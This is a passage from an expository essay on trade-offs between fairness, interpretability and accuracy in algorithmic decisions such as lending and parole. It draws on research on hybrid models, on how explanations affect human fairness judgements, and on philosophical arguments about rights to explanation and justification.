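|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50% | 50% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 100% | 100% |
| Extra income each refused applicant needs | £1,000 | £5,000 |

A more faithful explanation wouldn't help Group D here, because its refused members really are £5,000 short. To help them, the lender would have to change the model or offer another way to qualify.

Comparing the average cost per refused applicant can hide a disparity if one group is refused more often. In the lender's original figures, 12 of the 60 people in Group A who would repay are refused, as are 12 of the 40 in Group D. If each needs to find £2,000, the average cost across everyone who would repay is £400 in Group A and £600 in Group D. An average cost also leaves out anyone who has no feasible way to get approved. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) treats a large share of such people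 in a group as a sign of unfairness.

### Rules for some people and a black box for others

A hybrid model decides some cases with short rules and sends the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts reoffending. It applies the first line that fits:

| Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No prior crimes, aged 30 or over | Will not reoffend |
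| More than five prior crimes, aged 24 to 30 | Will reoffend |
| One to three prior crimes, aged 30 or over | Will not reoffend |
| Anyone else | Ask the black box |

No defendant under 24 fits any of the rules, so the black box decides every one of their cases.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a hybrid model's transparency as the share of people its rules handle. They measure unfairness by coverage disparity, the largest difference in this share between any two groups. If a lender's rules handle 70 of 100 applicants in Group A and 40 of 100 in Group D, transparency is 55 per cent and coverage disparity is 30 percentage points. Coverage disparity doesn't depend on what the model decides, so a hybrid model can satisfy statistical parity and still have a large coverage disparity.

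They measured this disparity by age, gender and race on three datasets: the COMPAS data on reoffending, census data on income, and survey data on employment. They used four learning methods, each with ten settings that varied the transparency. For every setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it. They kept the models that were almost as accurate as a reference model with similar transparency, and tested them on new data.

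Some disparities were close to 1, meaning the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method on the COMPAS data, the rules generally handled a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other racial groups. Disparities tended to be largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of people, partly because the overall share handled limits how large the disparity can be. With two groups of equal size, the disparity can be at most 0.2 if the rules handle 10 per cent of people, but it can reach 1 if they handle half.

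Chance also affected who got a readable decision. At intermediate levels of transparency, many people got a rule-based decision from some models but not from others that were about equally accurate.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then modified two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a coverage disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This substantially reduced disparities on new data. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models needed few or no extra rules. But the cap did little to reduce the role of chance for individuals.

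The cap often made the predictions fairer too, although the average improvement across all models was modest. The most transparent models improved most. When the researchers tightened the cap on gender disparity from 0.25 to 0.05 on the COMPAS data, one method's average equal-opportunity gap fell from about 0.25 to 0.18, and its parity gap from about 0.22 to 0.16. Because the models predict reoffending, the equal-opportunity gap here is the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly flags people who go on to reoffend.

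A readable decision can be worse for the person who gets it if it is less accurate. A defendant with six prior crimes can see exactly why the rules predict reoffending, but the black box might have made a more accurate prediction. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether disadvantaged groups understand decisions better when the rules handle more of their cases.

### When a worse explanation wrongs someone

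Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest asking what caused the difference. A letter that mentions a woman's high grades because she has high grades is legitimately personal, but a disclaimer that appears because of an applicant's race is not. This test works well for the disclaimers but less well for the Saudi letters. The errors in those letters came from people's work experience, not their gender, yet women still received more false explanations than men.

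A false explanation wrongs the person who relies on it, even if everyone else gets an equally bad one. For example, an applicant has a complaint if the lender tells them to change something that was already in their favour. Unequal explanations give the applicant a further complaint if group membership caused the difference, or if the lender could easily have corrected it but did not. Differences in length or emphasis matter much less if all applicants can understand the decision, contest it and find out what to change.

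Identical letters may still fail this test if one group finds them harder to understand or act on. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for groups being equally able to understand and act on explanations, and say that no existing metric measures it.

### Would worse explanations for everyone be fairer?

A lender can close any gap in explanation quality by making the better explanations worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises fairness methods that work this way, and draws on what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for everyone to be equally badly off than for some to be better off than others. Suppose the lender can choose between these explanation methods:

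| Method | Agreement with the model, Group A | Agreement with the model, Group D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Levelled down | 80% | 80% | None |
| Best for the worse-served group | 93% | 86% | 7 points |

A lender that looks only at the gap will choose the levelled-down method, which gives more people in Group A false explanations and helps nobody in Group D. An egalitarian can coherently reply that this method is better in one respect, because it is more equal, without claiming that it is better overall. But that reply gives the lender no reason to choose the method. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be more appropriate to choose the explanations that are most faithful for the worst-served group, here those in the last row.

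If Groups A and D were competing for a fixed number of loans, better advice on how to qualify would give Group A an advantage at Group D's expense. Making Group A's explanations worse could then help Group D, but the lender could remove the advantage by improving Group D's advice instead.

The same problem arises with a cap on coverage disparity. A lender whose rules handle 70 per cent of Group A and 40 per cent of Group D could meet the cap by sending another 30 in every 100 Group A applicants to the black box. The two methods that Jabbar Zare and colleagues modified also let designers set a minimum transparency. If the lender requires the rules to handle at least 55 per cent of all applicants, it can't close the gap only by lowering Group A's coverage. It could still equalise coverage at 55 per cent, in which case 15 in every 100 Group A applicants would lose a readable decision and 15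 in every 100 Group D applicants would gain one.

If the lender can't make Group D's explanations more faithful, it should leave Group A's as they are and tell the people who use the explanations how often those explanations are wrong for each group.

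## Do explanations help people make fairer decisions?

Many lenders use a model only to advise a loan officer, who makes the final decision. Advocates of explanations often argue that an officer who sees the reasons behind unfair advice can correct it. Testing this claim means checking whether explanations make the officer's decisions fairer. Many researchers have instead asked whether people feel that a system is fair or notice that it is biased. Explanations can change both without making anyone's decisions fairer.

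### Feeling that a system is fair

Much of the early research measured how people felt about a system. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared several styles of explanation. Explanations that showed the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice differences in how fairly the system treated different cases. Explanations that described how each feature influenced a decision made people more confident that they understood the model and made it seem fairer. A lender could therefore make an unfair model seem fairer by choosing the second style.

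Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people's sense of fairness depends on an AI's recommendations or on the explanations shown with them. They recruited 600 people online, who each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each one. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

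The highlighted words came from two real models that used different vocabularies but gave matching recommendations for all 14 biographies. Six recommendations were wrong, and all followed gender stereotypes. The AI mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors. Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who saw relevant words. The advice was equally unfair in both cases, though people may reasonably give a lower rating to a procedure that relies on gender.

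People's sense of fairness also depends on why they think groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. With no information about how accurate a separate model for each race would be, participants preferred a system equally accurate for both. When they learned that separate models were, for example, 88 per cent accurate for one race and 78 per cent for the other, they often thought it fairer to keep that difference. An explanation that makes a gap look natural could therefore make a system seem fairer without narrowing the gap.

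### Noticing bias

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people notice bias against women in loan decisions. They asked 350 US participants to judge whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that approved three in five men but only two in five women. The researchers used real loan records, to which they had added gender and university. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

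In the first ten applications, before anyone had mentioned fairness, the chart helped people notice bias only when it showed gender. In that case, it lowered their rating of the AI's fairness by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When the bias was based on applicants' universities, the chart had no significant effect on the rating. Some participants accepted the model's bias against women's colleges and wrote that an applicant had not gone to a good college.

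### Making fairer decisions

The charts made participants' decisions less fair in both cases:

| Effect of showing the chart | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men approved | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

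Participants who saw gender in the chart were more likely to recognise the bias, yet they approved fewer women. They still made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone, but the charts reduced that advantage. The charts also raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, though this is weak evidence in their favour. Goyal and colleagues built the data so that women repaid less often, so following the model's bias could make decisions more accurate.

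The harm may continue after people stop seeing explanations. Goyal and colleagues cite a rental housing study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model's predictions and explanations.

In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the effect of explanations on decisions depended on which words they showed. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 per cent of the men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, while those that showed relevant words widened it.

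But participants did not get better at recognising bad advice. They were right about 59 per cent of the time without explanations, 57 per cent with relevant words and 58 per cent with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw relevant words, but their overrides were no more accurate. The gender gap narrowed because people who saw gendered words mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but more men professors. A lender would get a similar result if its officers approved more good borrowers in Group D and refused more good borrowers in Group A.

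Distrust led people to override more of the AI's recommendations, with correct and mistaken overrides rising at about the same rate. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who gave it the highest.

Seeing that a model used gender made people's decisions more equal in the occupation experiment but less equal in the loan experiment. This may be because the gendered highlights offered few legitimate reasons for a recommendation, while the loan charts also listed the applicant's job, employment status and loan size. Participants who dismissed gender could still find other reasons to agree with the model, and some used those reasons to justify refusing a woman a loan. If so, an explanation increases agreement when it contains enough reasons that look relevant, even if one of them is plainly objectionable.

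### Disclosing a model's bias

A lender could instead tell its officers directly that the model is biased. After the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the AI's approval rate for women was only about 65 per cent of its rate for men, and that the ratio should be at least 80 per cent. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women.

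For people without charts, learning both facts lowered their rating of the AI's fairness but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. For people with charts, learning both facts raised the share of women they approved by 10 percentage points and the ratio of women's to men's approvals by 0.16. Most of this gain reversed the harm from the charts. The ratio was only 0.03 higher than among people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, and that difference was not significant. A lender that shows its officers feature attributions should therefore also tell them about known biases, but giving them both has not been shown to make decisions fairer than giving them neither.

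Disclosure did not persuade everyone to question the model. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed disclosure, shown beside each recommendation. Their 48 US participants, split equally between Black and White men and women, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted real criminal records so that Black and White candidates, and men and women, had the same histories and reoffending rates. Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias and how much each feature contributed to it. The advice was right half the time, and the figures in the charts were random.

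For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap fell sharply, but so did the gap that chance alone would produce:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
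| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Suppose an unbiased participant is right 60 per cent of the time. With only four candidates of each race, they might easily judge three correctly in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. Gaps due to chance tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The expected gaps in the table are calculated for unbiased participants, and the measured gaps are no larger.

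The gap in accuracy between men and women also fell, from 24.5 to 11.0 points, although the charts showed only race. One would expect this if the number of decisions caused the improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a pre-study simulation found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the expected gaps suggest otherwise.

Participants also appeared to get better at denying parole. On average, 45 per cent of a participant's denials were correct when they decided alone, compared with 63 per cent when they saw the charts. The 45 per cent figure is an average of individual rates, which are erratic when someone denies parole to only one or two people. More than half of all the denials made alone must have been correct, because half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended and participants deciding alone were right about 60 per cent of the time. This improvement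 may therefore also be partly an effect of the number of decisions.

The charts made the system significantly harder to use. They did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, and participants correctly identified which group the AI was biased against in only 60 per cent of answers. The study's title therefore overstates its results. In a fairer test, participants would make the same number of decisions in every condition.

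### Advice that nobody can check

An officer who wants to correct unfair advice has to know which recommendations to reject. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations help with this only when people can use them to check the answer. For example, an AI might predict that a maze has a way out and highlight the route. Anyone can check the route by following it, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

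Fok lists 29 tests of explanations that compare people who had AI advice with people alone and the AI alone. People with AI advice did better than both in all five tests where the explanation let them check the answer. They also did better than both in three other tests, but there they did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining 21 tests, including one on lending, they did not do better than both.

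A list of the features behind a credit score can't show whether an applicant will repay. If the reasons match the officer's expectations, they may only make the officer more confident, and if they don't, the officer may explain them away. Fok considers the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant here. A lender that replaces its 250 trees with the six-line table will find its model easier to audit, but its officers still won't know which applicants the table has misjudged. Showing people how a model works can even make them worse at correcting its large mistakes, as happened in the apartment-price experiments.

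Unfairness between groups is even harder to check, because officers see one file at a time and the lender's 10-point opportunity gap is visible only when many files are compared.

### When the visible feature is not the problem

The experiments suggest that people judge a system's fairness largely by whether they can see it using a sensitive feature. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is a poor guide to fairness between groups. A model can give no weight to gender or race and still disadvantage a group through correlated features, such as attendance at a women's college. A model can also use a sensitive feature to correct an unfair measure. For example, richer students can afford more coaching and more attempts at a test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups.

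Suppose the lender learns that its score underestimates how reliably members of Group D repay, and adds points to correct this. Of the 40 people in Group D who would repay, the model now approves 32 instead of 28, which closes the gap with Group A. An officer sees "belongs to Group D" among the reasons for four approvals, considers this unfair and refuses all four. The gap returns to 10 percentage points, and the officer believes they have prevented discrimination. If the lender had used postcodes to disadvantage Group D, the same officer might have seen nothing wrong.

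Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles and found seven common claims about the benefits of explanations for fairness. Some authors claimed simply that explanations help achieve fairness. Others claimed that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it or judge whether a system is fair. Others still claimed that explanations make systems seem fairer or let people act on their own ideas of fairness. Many of these claims were vague, lacked a moral justification or went beyond what explanation methods could do.

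Deck and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of explanation they mean, which kind of fairness it should improve, how, and for whom. A lender could ask the same of a vendor that promises "fair and explainable" advice. If the vendor's only evidence is that users rated the system fair, the lender doesn't know whether its officers would make fairer decisions.

### Online participants and loan officers

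None of the main experiments tested professionals. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants spent about 10 to 13 minutes on the task and earned an extra five pence for each correct answer. Nobody lost a loan or a job because of a mistake. Loan officers have training, legal duties and managers who may question an override. They may also be able to ask an applicant for more documents, and they see far more cases than the 14 or 20 in these experiments.

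These differences could work in either direction. Experienced officers may know which features act as proxies, including some that a layperson would miss. They may also be more inclined to follow a system that their employer has approved, especially if they have to justify every override. Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle the matter. Fok's list includes a study of sepsis treatment in which explanations did not help people outperform both the AI and unaided judgement, but Fok compares performance, not fairness.

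The researchers also chose the cases and the errors. Schoeffer and colleagues included many wrong recommendations that followed stereotypes, and Goyal and colleagues invented the link between gender and repayment. These choices make an effect easier to detect, but its size at a real lender harder to predict. Goyal and colleagues note that US law forbids lenders to consider gender in loan decisions, so American loan officers are much more likely to encounter bias through a proxy, and the charts did not help people notice that kind of bias.

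A lender could test its own officers on past applications, with explanations for a random half of them. It would see whether explanations change approval rates for each group, but it would have repayment records only for applicants who got loans.

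## Does any of the three objectives have moral priority?

A lender that seems unable to make its model both readable and fair should check that it really has to choose before asking which has moral priority. Theorems and experiments show conflicts between measures, such as the number of lines in a table and the gap in approval rates. These measures are proxies for things people care about, such as just treatment and knowing where they stand, and they can conflict even when those underlying values don't.

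### From measures to values

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) describes trade-offs with accuracy using two sets of models. One is the Rashomon set, the models almost as accurate as the best one. The other contains the models that meet some further requirement, such as fitting on one page or approving both groups at equal rates. If the sets overlap, the lender can meet the requirement while losing almost no accuracy. If they don't, the loss is the difference in accuracy between the best model overall and the best model that meets the requirement.

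Many writers on ethics and policy ask whether a value such as openness is worth a given loss of accuracy, say 2 per cent more wrong decisions, and expect the answer to determine which model to use. Fazelpour objects that this makes sense only if the measures capture the values, the model's output settles the decision, and the effects stay the same over time. The same assumptions underlie claims that interpretability conflicts with fairness, though Fazelpour discusses only conflicts with accuracy.

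The lender's measure of accuracy may be wrong for one group. In the opening example, 60 of the 100 applicants in Group D would default. Suppose the lender counts anyone who misses two payments as a defaulter, and eight of the 60 have irregular wages and would catch up and repay in full. The model refuses all eight, and nobody in Group A is in this position. Approving the eight would have these effects:

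| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the lender's records | 84% | 80% |
| Accuracy at predicting who repays in full | 80% | 84% |
| Parity gap | 24 points | 16 points |

Approving the eight improves both fairness and accuracy, but accuracy appears to fall by four points when measured against the records. Fazelpour gives a real example from healthcare, in which a model used spending on patients to measure how much care they needed, although spending was an especially unreliable measure for Black patients. A designer who finds a trade-off should therefore check the measures before deciding what to sacrifice.

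Measures of interpretability can also fail to serve their purpose. Fazelpour cites a study in which people trusted predictions less after learning that a simple decision tree had produced them, although the tree's simplicity was meant to encourage trust. If the lender shortens its table from nine lines to six and applicants understand both versions equally well, it may lose fairness without improving their understanding.

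The model's accuracy also matters less than the accuracy of the decisions loan officers make with it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate AI system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. A lender could therefore make better decisions with a less accurate model. But the experiment didn't vary the systems' readability, so it doesn't show that a more readable model would help. Officers can also make a fair model's outcomes unfair by overriding it.

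Fazelpour warns that equalising approval rates now may widen the gap between groups later, because defaults damage credit scores and make later loans harder to get. To raise Group D's approval rate to 54 per cent, the lender would have to approve 24 more members of the group. Only 12 of the members it now refuses would repay, so at least 12 of the new borrowers would default.

Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts will remain, and that a wider view reveals new ones. Giving applicants and staff a say may improve the design but delay it. Defining a "good applicant" precisely makes the lender's choices easier to inspect, but a vague definition can help people with different priorities work together.

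### What better modelling can settle

Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that designers can sometimes resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without appealing to moral values. They say a trade-off is genuine only if the designer can't have both and the choice is hard because each option is better in some relevant respect. A designer who shows that either condition fails no longer faces a trade-off.

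The lender could show that the first condition fails by finding a short table as accurate as its 250 trees. Grote and Buchholz use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an example of the second condition failing. The choice there isn't hard because accuracy clearly comes first. Researchers use AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses to test in experiments, and nobody yet understands protein folding well enough to make an interpretable model a serious alternative.

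They also say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. By contrast, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved mathematically that some measures of fairness conflict. However, Grote and Buchholz point to Beigang (2023), who used causal analysis to redefine two conflicting measures so that a model could satisfy both. A lender would still have to decide whether the new definitions captured what it meant by fairness.

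Their second solution depends on first deciding what the model is for. A lender could declare that its only aim is to predict defaults, and accuracy would then take priority as easily as it does with proteins. But that aim excludes applicants' interests, and deciding whether to count them is a moral choice. Grote and Buchholz accept that some trade-offs may have no solution of this kind.

Suppose the lender has corrected its records, tested its models with loan officers and searched for fairer tables. It might still face this choice, in invented figures:

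| | Six-line table | 250 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 168 | 168 |
| Good borrowers approved in Group A | 48 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Good borrowers approved in Group D | 28 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opportunity gap | 10 points | 2 points |
| Refused applicants | 116 | 116 |
| Refused applicants who get a misleading reason | None | 23 |

The models are equally accurate, but the trees are fairer by this measure and the table is easier to explain, so the lender needs a moral argument to choose between them.

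### The case for putting fairness first

Wrongful disadvantage seems bad in itself, but people usually want interpretability for what it helps them do, such as spotting errors or challenging a refusal. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper in which Krishnan treats interpretability as a means to goals such as fairness and recommends pursuing those goals directly by whatever methods work. On this view, the lender should choose the trees and find another way to achieve whatever the table was for.

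The argument is strongest for a narrow kind of fairness. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a commitment never to let race affect a patient's place in the queue for a kidney, regardless of the consequences. A lender that refused people because of their race would break a similar commitment. The table's 10-point gap is different, because a gap may be evidence of wrongful treatment without being a wrong in itself. The lender might even have to break the commitment to close the gap, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Measures of fairness also conflict with one another, so the lender can't apply "fairness first" until it has chosen a measure.

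Interpretability may also have more than instrumental value. Babic and colleagues suggest that giving reasons to someone disadvantaged by a decision can respect their dignity, even if the reasons don't improve the decision or help the person change it. Even if interpretability is valuable only as a means, it can be essential if nothing else would achieve the same end.

A lender that puts fairness first also has to check whether its decisions are fair. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that data on outcomes can reveal bias and that designers can correct it without explaining the model. This works for measuring a gap between groups. The lender can count how many good borrowers it approved in each group without examining any of its model's 250 trees, although it has to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid.

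Deciding whether a gap is wrongful takes more information. Babic and colleagues imagine hospitals that treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and refuse Black patients four times as often as White patients. White patients may simply be sicker, or the hospitals may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same either way, but the second explanation may undermine the hospitals' justification. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine how the hospitals measure illness. That requires understanding the system, but not necessarily a model that people can read line by line.

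### The case for putting explanation first

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people have a moral right to an explanation. It treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and it must do so better than the alternatives would and without imposing too great a burden.

The interest here is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them. One of Vredenburgh's examples is a complex, secret model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and couldn't find anyone to explain why.

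Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation, neither of which a counterfactual provides. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to either. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards. A refused borrower might learn from the first that the lender counts heavy credit use against applicants because heavy users more often fall behind, and from the second that paying down a balance generally makes it easier to keep up with payments.

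Evidence of unfairness may not be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests and got none of them. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and wouldn't know whether the test measured anything relevant to the job. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why a decision-maker thinks a feature matters before they can challenge its use. An audit of outcomes might catch the unfairness, but it wouldn't help an individual applicant argue their case.

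The explanations have to be simple enough to use and accurate enough to rely on. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts to help people apply them. For example, the Australian government's algorithm for detecting benefit overpayments assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once people knew the method, they could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

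For Vredenburgh, how much explanation people can demand depends on the stakes, and the right doesn't apply to trivial decisions. When a decision imposes serious harm or distributes something people are entitled to, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to meet the rules. For other important benefits, such as jobs, explanations can be more general. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when discussing US law, which would put the lender under the stricter standard. But a complex model may be acceptable if simpler rules describe it well enough for people to act on. A lender that accepted the right could therefore keep its 250 trees, provided it sent fewer misleading letters and gave applicants access to free advice.

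### Objections to a right to explanation

Krishnan doubts that "interpretability" is clear enough to serve as a requirement. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan also argues that describing what caused an output doesn't justify it. If someone asks a colleague why they gave a certain answer, describing the neurons firing in their brain wouldn't answer the question. This is a serious objection to sending applicants only a list of feature attributions. It is a weaker objection to Vredenburgh's view, which asks for the reasons behind the rules and links the right to an explanation with specific uses of it.

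Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. If someone can check an output independently, they don't need the explanation. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a mole is cancerous can order a biopsy. Other outputs, such as the choice of the best job candidate, have no independent check, so people have to judge the criteria behind them. Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods can't reveal those criteria reliably. These methods may use familiar features to describe patterns that people can't put into words, and nobody can check the description without already understanding the patterns. An unfamiliar proxy for race could therefore go unnoticed.

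Loans fall between Robbins's categories, because a lender can check its predictions only for the borrowers it approved. An explanation can help a refused applicant spot an error in their file, such as a debt they have already paid off, though Robbins is right that it can't assure them the model is fair. Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes whenever interpretability is a requirement, so the argument gives the lender a reason to prefer the table to the trees.

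Another objection is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz argue that useful explanations must be true and open to independent checks, and that these demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. A general right to explanation would then make decisions worse, so self-advocacy alone can't justify it. They think that legality, fairness and trust can still justify detailed explanations in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. The accuracy objection is weakest where a short table predicts as well as a black box, as in the lender's remaining choice. In that example, choosing the explainable option widens the gap between the groups instead.

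Buijsman suggests that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. An opaque system could support them, provided their explanation didn't refer to it. For example, loan officers could apply published criteria, use the trees only to identify files that deserve a second look, and give their own reasons for a refusal. The lender would still need to check that officers weren't refusing everyone the trees had flagged and finding a reason afterwards.

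### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions have a stronger claim to a justification than to an explanation. They distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His wish to find out explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen a doctor without putting anyone at risk.

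An explanation can be clear without justifying the decision. Babic and colleagues imagine adding a penalty for driving a red sports car to a simple, fair rule for allocating organs. People who understood the new rule would trust it less. The visible penalty for women in the Taiwanese credit table is a more realistic example.

People can also have good reason to trust something they don't understand. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because there is good evidence that it relieves pain, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Similarly, the lender might defend its trees by showing that they predict repayment well, treat both groups acceptably and use only relevant facts. Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which considers whether the trial judge's reasons support the ruling rather than what the judge was really thinking.

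The comparison works less well for discrimination, where the real cause of a decision can make it wrong. Suppose a lender can give good reasons for refusing heavily indebted people. If its model refused one such applicant because of their postcode and approved others with the same debts, those reasons don't justify the refusal. The hiring models that generated neutral reasons for biased decisions created the same problem. Babic and colleagues accept an exception in law when there is evidence that a judge took a bribe, and evidence of discrimination should count in the same way.

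A justification therefore has to cover how the lender treats similar cases, as well as the individual decision. The lender can supply some of the evidence without a readable model, by comparing matched applicants and checking outcomes for each group. But it can't justify a refusal with a plausible argument composed afterwards that ignores what the model did.

Vredenburgh disagrees with Babic and colleagues less than their terms suggest. Vredenburgh's normative explanation gives the reasons for a rule and its application, which is much of what Babic and colleagues mean by a justification. But Vredenburgh also wants people to learn what they can do to succeed, which a justification may not tell them. A lender could convincingly defend refusing a loan without telling the applicant how to qualify next time.

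Asking for a justification doesn't settle which objective comes first. Babic and colleagues leave open how to balance competing moral theories, and whether to judge the process, the outcomes or both. Their approach requires the lender to defend its choice to the people who lose by it. It would have to justify accepting the wider gap to good borrowers in Group D if it keeps the table, or justify the misleading letters to the applicants who get them if it switches to the trees.

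### One scale, a strict ranking or judgement

The three objectives could be morally related in several ways. They might be comparable on a single scale, so that enough of one makes up for a loss of another. One might outrank the others, however large the loss to them. Or they might have no common scale or fixed order, so that the lender has to judge each case. Grote and Buchholz take no position on whether such choices are hard because people don't know enough, because the values have no common measure, or because the options are "on a par", meaning comparable, although neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

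With a single scale, the lender has to put a price on each loss. Say it counts each misleading letter as one unit of harm. Its choice then depends on how much harm it assigns to each percentage point of the opportunity gap:

| Harm per point of the gap | Total harm, six-line table | Total harm, 250 trees | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 20 | 26 | Table |
| 4 units | 40 | 30 | Trees |

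The calculation shows the lender's priorities, but the loan records can't show how much weight each objective should get. Measuring the objectives on a single scale would also let the lender do almost anything for a large enough gain. For example, it could knowingly penalise women if doing so made enough letters more accurate.

A strict ranking prevents such exchanges but can lead to absurd choices. If reducing the gap always came first, the lender would have to choose the trees even if they narrowed the gap by only a tenth of a point and made all 116 letters misleading. If accurate explanations always came first, it would have to accept a 40-point gap to spare one applicant a misleading letter. None of the arguments for priority supports going this far. The right that Vredenburgh defends, for instance, applies only when the burdens it imposes are tolerable.

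A ranking is more plausible if it puts a limited duty first. The lender could commit never to count a protected attribute against an applicant and never to send a reason it knows to be false, then weigh the remaining gains and losses. The Taiwanese table's penalty for women would break the first commitment. The second would require the lender to correct or withhold any letter it found misleading, which might make the trees acceptable. These commitments still need interpretation. For example, a lower cutoff for Group D would help its members but would also count membership of Group A against some applicants.

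If the objectives are plural, the lender may reasonably choose either model. The right choice can also vary with the circumstances. Vredenburgh argues that correcting mistakes in loan decisions matters more where people need credit to get an education, and that detailed explanations of any one set of criteria matter less where banks have to use several scoring models. A lender might therefore insist on a readable table for student loans but accept the trees for small overdrafts.

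This flexibility could become an excuse for choosing whatever is most profitable. Babic and colleagues imagine a health service that first treats the sickest patients, then switches to treating the poorest after noticing a racial imbalance. The treated patients may look balanced overall, but the service still has to disclose and justify the switch. So does a lender that keeps the table because applicants can understand it, then replaces it with the trees, citing fairness, once applicants start winning appeals.

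## Which choices does the law already settle?

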